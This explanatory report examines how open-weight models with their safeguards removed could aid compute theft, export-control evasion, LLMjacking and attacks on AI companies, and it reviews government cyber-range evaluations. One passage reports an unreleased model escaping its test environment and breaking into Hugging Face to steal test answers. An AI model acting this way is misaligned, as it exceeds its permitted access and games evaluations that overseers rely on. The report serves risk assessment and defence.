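# How a misused open model could help someone illicitly obtain computing power and AI secrets

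## What is the worry, and who would act on it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. The worry is that someone could take such a model, remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, connect it to a web browser and a command line, and use it to obtain the computing power AI runs on and the confidential knowledge of the companies that build it. Both are hard to get legitimately. People stole both before any model could help them, so the seriousness of the worry depends on how much a freely available model would add, and for whom.

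### Why the developer loses control

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the company that made them keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Every request therefore passes through machines the company controls. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), such a company can identify its customers, watch for misuse, enforce its rules, and change or withdraw the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to its model GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published a few months later, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

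A downloaded model runs without its maker, who has no account to close and no log to read. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that rate limits, access controls and monitoring stop working once a model is downloaded. The user can also switch off any filter that came with the file. Hosting platforms can still delete their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, counts this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can look for a copy that someone else has saved.

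Refusals are no more durable, because a developer trains them into the weights and anyone who holds the weights can train them out again. Few people who use the resulting "uncensored" models need to know how to make one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else. (The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.) In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The tags are weak evidence, because they don't establish that the alterations worked, and a model that refuses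 nothing may still be bad at fraud.

The same openness makes these models useful. Researchers can inspect them, hospitals and banks can run them without sending data to a third party, and security teams can adapt them for defence.

The largest open models also need a lot of computing power and people who know how to run them, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable ones to concentrate among well-resourced actors. Someone hoping to steal computing power would need some before the model could help them get more. Running a model takes far less than training one, so this is still possible, but someone with only a laptop could not run a frontier model. They could pay a hosting company to run it, but then a company could again notice what they were doing.

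### Agents, compute and AI secrets

An agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to this definition that the outcomes along the way are uncertain and that the system works with little or no human oversight. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier, but an agent can also send it, read the answer and reply, and it can do this for as many suppliers as its user can afford. Evaluators have measured how reliably open models manage such tasks, with mixed results.

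Compute is the computing power needed to train or run AI models, whether from owned chips or rented cloud services. The most important chips are specialised processors, many made by the American company Nvidia. Training a leading model requires large numbers of them working together in data centres.

Whether compute is scarce depends on the buyer. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reported in November that manufacturers were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts, amid a memory shortage, and that financial firms were paying anyway. Yet The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply at around the same time. Both accounts can be true, because new servers can become more expensive to build while rents on existing ones fall. Together they suggest that a lawful customer with money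 had little trouble renting chips in late 2026.

Cheaper rents do not end the shortage for a company under export restrictions, because the law limits its access to chips. The United States requires licences to send its most advanced AI chips to certain countries, China above all. But the rules have let Chinese companies rent time on leading Nvidia processors that they could not legally buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The US Commerce Department moved against this on November 16, 2026, with an interim rule that tightens restrictions on sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and adds a licence requirement for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule takes effect only after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's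 *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), so it was not yet in force in early December.

Rules of this kind rely on data centres knowing who is using their computers remotely, which may be hard to establish. Customer checks are the procedures a seller uses to find out who is buying and for whom. Banks have long run them and call them "know your customer", or KYC, checks. A check on a buyer of computing power may cover the person's identity, the company's ownership or the intended use, and a false answer about any one of these can defeat the purpose of checking the others.

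AI secrets are an AI company's unpublished model weights, training methods, code, data and chip designs. They are worth stealing because they cost far more to develop than to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are files that can be copied for almost nothing, and a training method may fit in a short document or an engineer's memory. As of December 2025, the report had identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though it noted other security breaches at leading AI companies.

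Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in to steal its weights. One method is distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs. Anyone who can ask the model enough questions can attempt this, so the obstacle is the provider's control over accounts.

### Three threat models

In security planning, a threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what obstacles they face. Three threat models cover most of the ways an uncensored agent might help someone illicitly obtain computing power or AI secrets.

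In one version of the worry, somebody buys or rents compute under a false identity or for a falsely stated purpose. The likeliest actors are firms under export restrictions, the brokers who supply them, and in some cases a state backing both. Where hardware is involved, the offence is often diversion, meaning that export-controlled goods go to a buyer or country other than the one declared. These actors generally have money and staff, but they need licences, have to pass customer checks and risk prosecution. Those seeking physical chips also have to move heavy equipment across borders. An agent could take over some of the correspondence and record-keeping, but it cannot grant a licence or physically move the hardware.

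Cloud account abuse involves different actors, mostly criminals working alone or in groups, who may use the computing power themselves or resell it. They use cloud services under false identities, with other people's credentials, or without paying the bill. The newest form is LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the account holder's expense. Any one account yields little before the provider or the victim notices the bill, so a large haul requires many accounts and a lot of repetitive work. In theory, this is where an AI agent fits best, because agents are suited to repetitive work. De Gregorio expects criminal groups to operate faster, at larger scale and with less overhead, and people with only basic technical knowledge to attempt attacks that were previously beyond them.

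The third threat model is the theft of confidential information from an AI company, which has the widest range of possible actors. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises a scale of attacks on model weights devised by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scale runs from amateurs to professional opportunists, crime syndicates and insiders, routine operations by the most capable state-level institutions, and those institutions' top-priority operations. RAND defines a professional opportunist as one competent person with a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and personal equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some AI companies have committed to protecting their weights against syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It also finds that AI data centres may be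 unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Ranking attackers by skill works poorly for insiders, because an employee or contractor who already has access to the files needs no help getting in. The obstacles they face are internal monitoring, the difficulty of using or selling what they take, and fear of being caught. A model might help an insider understand stolen material, but it would help little with the theft itself.

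Vague labels hide these differences. Zhang read the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published as of April 2026 and found that several referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without explaining either term, while others described no attacker at all. One company, Magic, specified a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of compute. Most major developers of open-weight models had published nothing of the kind, although they, unlike developers of closed models, cannot correct a mistake after release.

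Zhang's remedy is to describe an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The list was designed for weapons and cyberattacks, but it is useful here too because an attacker can run short of any of the six. A good AI agent could plausibly replace some of the skill, knowledge and staff an attacker lacks, and it could save time. It is a poor substitute for money, and it cannot replace a warehouse or a trusted contact in another country.

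### What counts as uplift

Uplift is what a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools, money and helpers. Researchers sometimes measure it directly by giving a model to one of two similar groups and setting both the same task. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices restricted to internet search. Results like this depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they face.

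A trial of that sort is hard to imagine for chip smuggling or trade-secret theft, because doing the task properly would be a crime. The evidence has to come from court cases and company reports, which show what did and didn't stop real offenders, and from tests of what agents can do in safe settings. To connect the two kinds of evidence, we can ask of every claim that an open model would help which limit the model relaxes, by how much, and compared with what alternative.

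The last part of that test is the easiest to forget. Tse and colleagues note that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. The alternatives in this field are ordinary. A sanctioned firm can hire a clerk or pay a broker. A fraudster can buy ready-made tools from other criminals, who were selling phishing kits and ransomware as a service before capable agents existed. Either could also try a closed model, which will often be more capable, and hope that its provider doesn't notice. An open model's advantage over a closed one may therefore have little to do with ability and come instead from having no provider to monitor its use.

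A model that adds only a little risk may still be unsafe to release, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that modest increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable alone.

### Misuse, and models that act on their own

All of this concerns a person who misuses a model. A separate literature covers loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something nobody asked for. In one example from July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model with its safeguards switched off got out of its test environment during a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). No thief directed the model, and its weights were not public. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of the risks that open release amplifies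 because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though the red lines they adopt for judging a model do cover it.

Some tests for runaway AI are also relevant to misuse. Evaluators have used them to check whether an agent can obtain a server or earn enough to cover its costs, and a thief would want the same abilities. An agent that can rent a server in such a test could presumably rent one on a criminal's instructions, so the scores are evidence of what a misused model could do. Whether a model would do this unprompted is a question for research on runaway AI.

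## How capable are open models once their safeguards are gone?

Training a model not to refuse harmful tasks doesn't make it any better at them, so its usefulness to a thief depends on the skills it already had. Evaluators have measured hacking more closely than most of those skills, partly because governments worry about it and partly because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The results bear directly on the theft of AI secrets and some kinds of cloud account abuse, but much less on whether a model could persuade a chip supplier to make a sale.

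### From puzzles to simulated networks

Early tests used puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, in which a contestant breaks into a small program or website to retrieve a hidden piece of text. One set of these puzzles, Cybench, gives a rough picture of open models' hacking ability in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, recorded scores of 16.7% for the original DeepSeek R1, 40.0% for the later DeepSeek V3.1 and 49.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model of the same period, scored 73.5%.

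A model can do well on puzzles and still be unable to carry out an attack from beginning to end. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes puzzles as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing a real defender's monitoring. It gives these shortcomings as the reason the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started building larger test environments.

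A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which evaluators test how well an agent can carry out an attack. The agent must work out what is on the network, move from one machine to another, keep track of what it has learned and recover from its mistakes. Evaluators divide the attack into steps, so they can report how many steps the agent completes on average as well as how often it finishes the whole attack.

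AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in. No model completed the attack until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, did so in three of ten runs. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also closed, completed it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

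### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, its first estimate of the gap between open and closed models. It covers GLM-5.2, from Z.AI, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, two open models that looked likely to lead the field when they came out. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text (typically short words or parts of longer ones) that a model reads and writes.

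AISI measured the lag by matching each open model to the closed model that performed most like it and counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

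The open models did a little worse on long attacks. AISI gave each model ten runs at The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even when it was new. AISI treats ranges like this one as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them. It also can't tell from these results whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking knowledge or because it failed to follow a long plan. The difference matters because general progress on agents would fix the second problem without anyone training a model to hack.

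Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. This comparison is too favorable to V4-Pro because it got less far, so AISI also compared costs on only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On these, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. A difference of that size would matter to someone trying the same thing against hundreds of targets, but probably not to someone with a single valuable target.

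AISI got these scores from the models as published, and their safeguards barely interfered with the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in one category. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to how well an uncensored copy could hack.

A lag in months can also mislead because it doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. When closed models improve slowly, a model six months behind is nearly as good as the best, but after a sudden jump it may get only halfway through an attack that the best model can finish. AISI's July figures compared open models with closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made such a jump in the spring. AISI cautioned that the lag did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

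### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched the next strong open model, Kimi K3, as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI tested it together between those dates. They switched off the public safeguards on the American models in the comparison, so the scores compare the models' abilities, not what a criminal could get from each model in practice, where the closed models would refuse or block many requests.

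*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the two most reliable in six and seven of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations in these tests.

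One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45% by the standard statistical calculation. If the true rate were 10% and attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 would give 90%. A low success rate therefore offers little protection when attempts are easy to repeat and failures have no consequences, as on The Last Ones, which imposes no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt could alert the defenders and spoil all the later ones.

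K3 did worse when the work called for deep technical skill. UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The test measures how far a model gets towards turning a known flaw into working code that exploits it. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on the test, which is making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

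The Decoder, a technology news site, offered a possible reason. If Moonshot built K3 partly by distillation, training it on answers from Anthropic's Claude, those answers would have contained little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. K3 could then have caught up on ordinary tests without learning to write exploits. This is the site's own inference, though it fits the scores. If it is right, a closed developer's filters also limit the hacking skills that other models can gain by training on its model's answers.

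Any such handicap was short-lived, at least on simulated networks. Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and released the weights in November. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of both models on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview in June, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes it as a modest improvement on hacking tests. AISI treats Mythos 5 as representing the best of the closed models in June, although it is not Anthropic's best model. Neither Mythos 5 nor K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest range.

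K3.1 Pro is the first open model to reach this level. In July, AISI doubted whether an open model would repeat the spring's jump, but K3.1 Pro did, and the public could download it about five months after the closed model it matched. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, while the ability available to everyone has risen. However, three ranges are a small sample, and matching a closed model on them doesn't imply matching it at writing exploits.

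Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a slightly longer delay. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, the top open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. AISI's latest estimate concerns a different model, K3.1 Pro, so neither figure exactly confirms the other. Both still put the delay well under a year, though they measure it in different ways.

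AISI values the delay between closed and open models because it gives defenders warning. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before open models give similar abilities to people whom no company can monitor. If the delay stays the same while closed models improve faster, defenders will have to make more repairs in the same few months.

### What closed models can already do

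The best closed models of late 2026 give some idea of what open models may do next. In December AISI published results from a range called Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, as an AI company does. The agents had to take administrative control of the part of the network used for research.

AISI meant Zero Energy to be hard. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 of its runs. The fastest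 run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

A typical success took longer than the record. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at $429. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents received only the objective and that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools to reach it. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

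AISI had switched off the safeguards on these models, so the results show abilities that OpenAI's ordinary customers cannot get. An open model of equal ability would come without that protection. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, and if open models stay four to seven months behind, one would reach its level between March and June 2027. This estimate is extrapolated from a handful of models, and the delay could change. Open developers might also decide not to publish a model that strong. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the higher of its two risk levels. That rating applies to a model that can, for instance, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

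Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended, because a mistake in the network's set-up let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into outward-facing machines. The range's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI was there to respond to alerts. Zorz adds that the network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for part of their security. An agent succeeded once it gained control, without having to find anything valuable or get it out unnoticed.

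### Do the scores understate or overstate the danger?

The tests may understate what open models could do in the hands of a capable criminal. AISI says its July set-up probably underestimated the models slightly, because the testers made no special effort to get the best out of each one. The software around a model can also affect the results, since it supplies the tools, stores notes and decides when to try again. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model in isolation "materially understates the risk" and that evaluators should judge the whole system. Booz Allen is a consultancy that urges the American government to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence, so it has an interest in a high estimate of the risk. But the technical point is sound, and AISI makes a similar one about Zero Energy, saying that better software, a larger budget or a person steering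 the agent could all have improved the results.

For misuse, the most important omission from these tests is a person steering the agent. The tests measure what an agent does alone, but an actual thief would be watching. A person with modest skills could notice that the agent was repeating itself or tell it which machine to focus on. K3 stopped around the middle of The Last Ones on average, and a little help at the right moment might have got it further. AISI did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker, so these results don't show how large the effect would be.

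One reason the scores may overstate the danger is that The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software. Its designers also built in a route to the goal. Real networks may have defenders and defensive software, and may have no such route. They also contain years of accumulated clutter, which can confuse an intruder but may also hide a forgotten weakness. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks if someone directs it and has already obtained access.

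Some evidence suggests that models would do considerably worse against defenders. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, tested GPT-6 Astra on its own set of challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, but 52% on tasks that required the model to evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on evasion, so the newer model barely improved at the one skill that AISI's ranges hardly test. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

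This appears to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model defeated a hardened network in every completed run, most likely because the two evaluators mean different things by "hardened". AISI's test network, Zero Energy, followed good design practice but had nobody on duty, and the accidental foothold removed one of its barriers. For an AI company with a security team, the AISI result is therefore a warning about passive defences, such as passwords, permissions and network separation. The test did not measure how quickly the company's staff would have caught the intruder.

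Sceptics also make the broader argument, set out in Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Mythos Preview, that the launch of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe even though it equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This is a fair reply to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is less reassuring about open models, because the public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards and a company that can close accounts. K3.1 Pro will be a better test of the sceptics' view, but its weights had been public for only about a month when AISI published its results.

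How much to discount the scores depends on the target. For a small firm whose network nobody monitors, The Last Ones may be a fairly realistic test, and an attacker who steers the agent could do better than the averages suggest. For a well-staffed AI company, the scores probably overstate an agent's chances, because the test networks didn't penalize an intruder for setting off alarms. The scores also cover only hacking. AISI states that its results support no conclusions about other abilities, and evaluators test separately whether an agent can obtain compute.

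### What developers try before release

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can reduce the risk of misuse only before release. It can estimate how dangerous the model would become in the wrong hands and withhold it if the danger is too great, or it can try to make the model less capable of harm.

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI's researchers tested what attackers could do with the model after removing its refusals. They trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the altered model remained weaker in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than existing open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish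 the weights.

The study set a useful precedent by judging the model on what a determined user could turn it into, rather than on how it behaved at release. But its worst-case estimate was limited by what OpenAI's researchers could achieve. They had expertise and plenty of computing power, which most criminals lack, but they had limited time, whereas people who download a model can keep working on it for years with methods that don't exist yet. The conclusion also depended on a comparison with the models of mid-2025. A developer that repeated the exercise with an open model as strong as K3.1 Pro would have to make the case again, and might reach a different conclusion.

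Moonshot tried the second approach with K3.1 Pro. It cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The idea is that neither prompting nor further training can make a model use knowledge it never acquired. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the decision as coming amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could accelerate hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of making the model worse at hacking frank and unusual for a model launch.

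The effect seems to have been modest. Moonshot reports scores of 81.0% against 90.5% on a test it has not published, so outsiders can't check what the test contains or how hard it is. Even if we take the figures at face value, a model that scores 81% has kept most of the ability in question.

Moonshot also began removing hacking data late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more further training, and K3 had already learned whatever it could about hacking from its original data. Removing data from a later stage presumably limits what else the model learns but does little to reduce the skills it already has. The original K3 weights had been due for release in July, and no later decision could recall any copies people had made.

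AISI's December result is a further reason for caution, because K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks even after Moonshot had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Much of the work in these tests is reading output, writing small programs, keeping to a plan and correcting errors, which a good coding agent does every day. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical tasks at the command line, Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can remove examples of exploits from the training data, but it can hardly remove general computer skills, because customers pay for them.

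Removing data may still be worthwhile because it could leave a model weaker at the most specialised work, such as writing new exploits, where K3 was already far behind. Restoring the missing knowledge would require suitable data, computing power and some skill, which are harder to get than a ready-made uncensored copy.

### The hardware a large model needs

For most people the more immediate obstacle is the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, by Maier's account, and K3.1 Pro shares its base. Parameters are numbers that the computer has to hold in memory while the model runs. Even if each is heavily compressed to half a byte, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about a fortieth of that. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them could barely hold the parameters and would have almost no memory left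 for running the model. Servers normally hold eight such chips, so this model would need two servers, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters to produce each token. This makes it faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests. It doesn't greatly reduce the memory needed to hold the parameters, because the next token could require any of them.

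Buying servers is therefore realistic for a state, a large company or a well-funded criminal group, but not for a lone amateur. Paying a hosting company by the token is much cheaper because the company spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. AISI estimates that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs $46 this way, but the user gives up the privacy that made an open model attractive. Renting whole servers and installing the model on them falls between these two options in both cost and privacy. The company that owns the servers would know who was paying, even if it could not easily see what the model was doing.

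Smaller models need less hardware but are usually less capable, although size is an imperfect guide. In CAISI's 2025 scores, gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters and can run on a single data-centre chip, beat Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench by 49.5% to 40.0%. Kimi K2 Thinking won by 50.5% to 42.2% on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real software. If developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models, one chip will eventually be enough for skills that now require two expensive servers. Until then, the hardware requirement gives defenders some time on top of the four to seven months.

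## How has cloud computing been stolen so far?

Someone who can't afford the servers a large model needs may try to rent them at another person's expense. Thieves were doing this years before capable AI agents existed, often to mine cryptocurrency. Miners' computers compete to verify transactions for a reward of new coins, so mining turns computing power into money without customers. It also makes the thefts fairly easy to value, because the cloud provider's bill can be compared with what the coins were worth.

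### Two frauds that reached the courts

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, obtained about US$5.4 million of cloud services from late 2017 to early 2018, mostly by posing as the co-founder of an American video-game company. According to The Star (2022), nearly all of it came from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and about US$250,000 came from Google. American prosecutors also charged him, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* alleges that he was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume.

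The fraud ended because the bills went unpaid. AWS kept serving Ho even after he failed to pay US$1.8 million, then suspended the account in January 2018 after repeated attempts to collect payment had failed, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024). The American prosecutors alleged that the executive's finance staff had paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, though the executive eventually got the money back. Ho also used another man's name to get US$21 of AWS services. Police arrested him in September 2019, 20 months after the suspension, and in June 2022 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for this and other offences.

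Charles Parks, of Omaha, Nebraska, ran a similar scheme from January to August 2021. He took more than $3.5 million of services from two providers and mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He falsely told one provider that he was building an online training company. The providers questioned his usage and growing debts, but he put them off. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes.

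Both men earned much less than they cost their providers, so their mining would have lost money if they had paid for the computing themselves. Ho sold 203 of his roughly 1,470 coins for about S$350,000 (about US$250,000). At the same average price, all his coins would have been worth about US$1.8 million, a third of the price of the services. Parks mined less than 30 cents' worth of cryptocurrency for every dollar of computing.

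A thief who wanted the computing power for AI would get the full value of the services, so the $5.4 million in services matters more here than the value of the coins. Even that amount would have covered at most a few per cent of the cost of developing a leading model.

Paige Thompson, a former Seattle technology worker, stole computing power by breaking into AWS customers' accounts. She also stole the personal information of more than 100 million people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*. A court initially sentenced her to time served and five years' probation. Customer checks do little to stop a theft like hers, because the account belongs to an honest customer who has already passed them.

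### Stolen access to AI models

Break-ins of this kind now give thieves access to ready-to-use AI models, which are more convenient than bare machines. The large cloud providers offer these models and charge by the token. Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw intruders trying to steal this access in 2024 and named the practice LLMjacking, after large language models.

Sysdig warned at the time that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day, a figure it had calculated rather than seen on a victim's bill. It assumed that intruders would use Claude 2, an Anthropic model, at the provider's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute. At an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, counting input and output equally, that comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Sysdig multiplied this by four, assuming the intruders would reach the limit in four of the provider's regions at once, and arrived at $46,080.

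The thief would have to run at the limit around the clock without anyone noticing. Output text cost three times as much as input text, so a thief who sent long documents and received short answers would have run up a bill closer to $23,000.

As a security vendor, Sysdig has an interest in a frightening number, and Clark (2026), writing on its behalf in *LLMjacking evolved*, describes this one as a modelled worst case. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day. Some actual bills have also exceeded the original rate. The company's annual threat report described a victim who lost $30,000 in three hours, or $10,000 an hour, which is about five times the rate in the original calculation.

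Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with its security business Mandiant, provides evidence from a second company, as Mandiant had responded to several such break-ins during the year. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that charges in some of these cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the intruders. Sysdig's first estimate therefore looks reasonable for a bad day. We can't infer much about the typical victim, since security firms mostly see the cases that are bad enough for someone to call them in. Google also sells cloud services and security, so it isn't a disinterested source either.

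*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the victims were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, and included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Several had never switched on the AI services the intruders used, so presumably nobody there was monitoring their cost. In South Africa, the security company ESET warns that large telecoms firms and banks have become the main targets, though it concedes that there is little local data (Tredger, 2026, *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*).

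Some intruders use the models themselves and others sell the access. Tredger reports that one resale service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, when a legitimate plan cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers linked the service to nearly $1 million of charges at a single victim. The sellers would have needed some 16,000 monthly payments to take in that much, so they may well have earned far less than the charges they ran up, as Ho and Parks did. Sysdig found in 2024 that buyers of stolen access could include people whom AI companies had banned and organisations in sanctioned countries. Such access lets a barred buyer use a closed model, but it doesn't provide the machines to train a new one.

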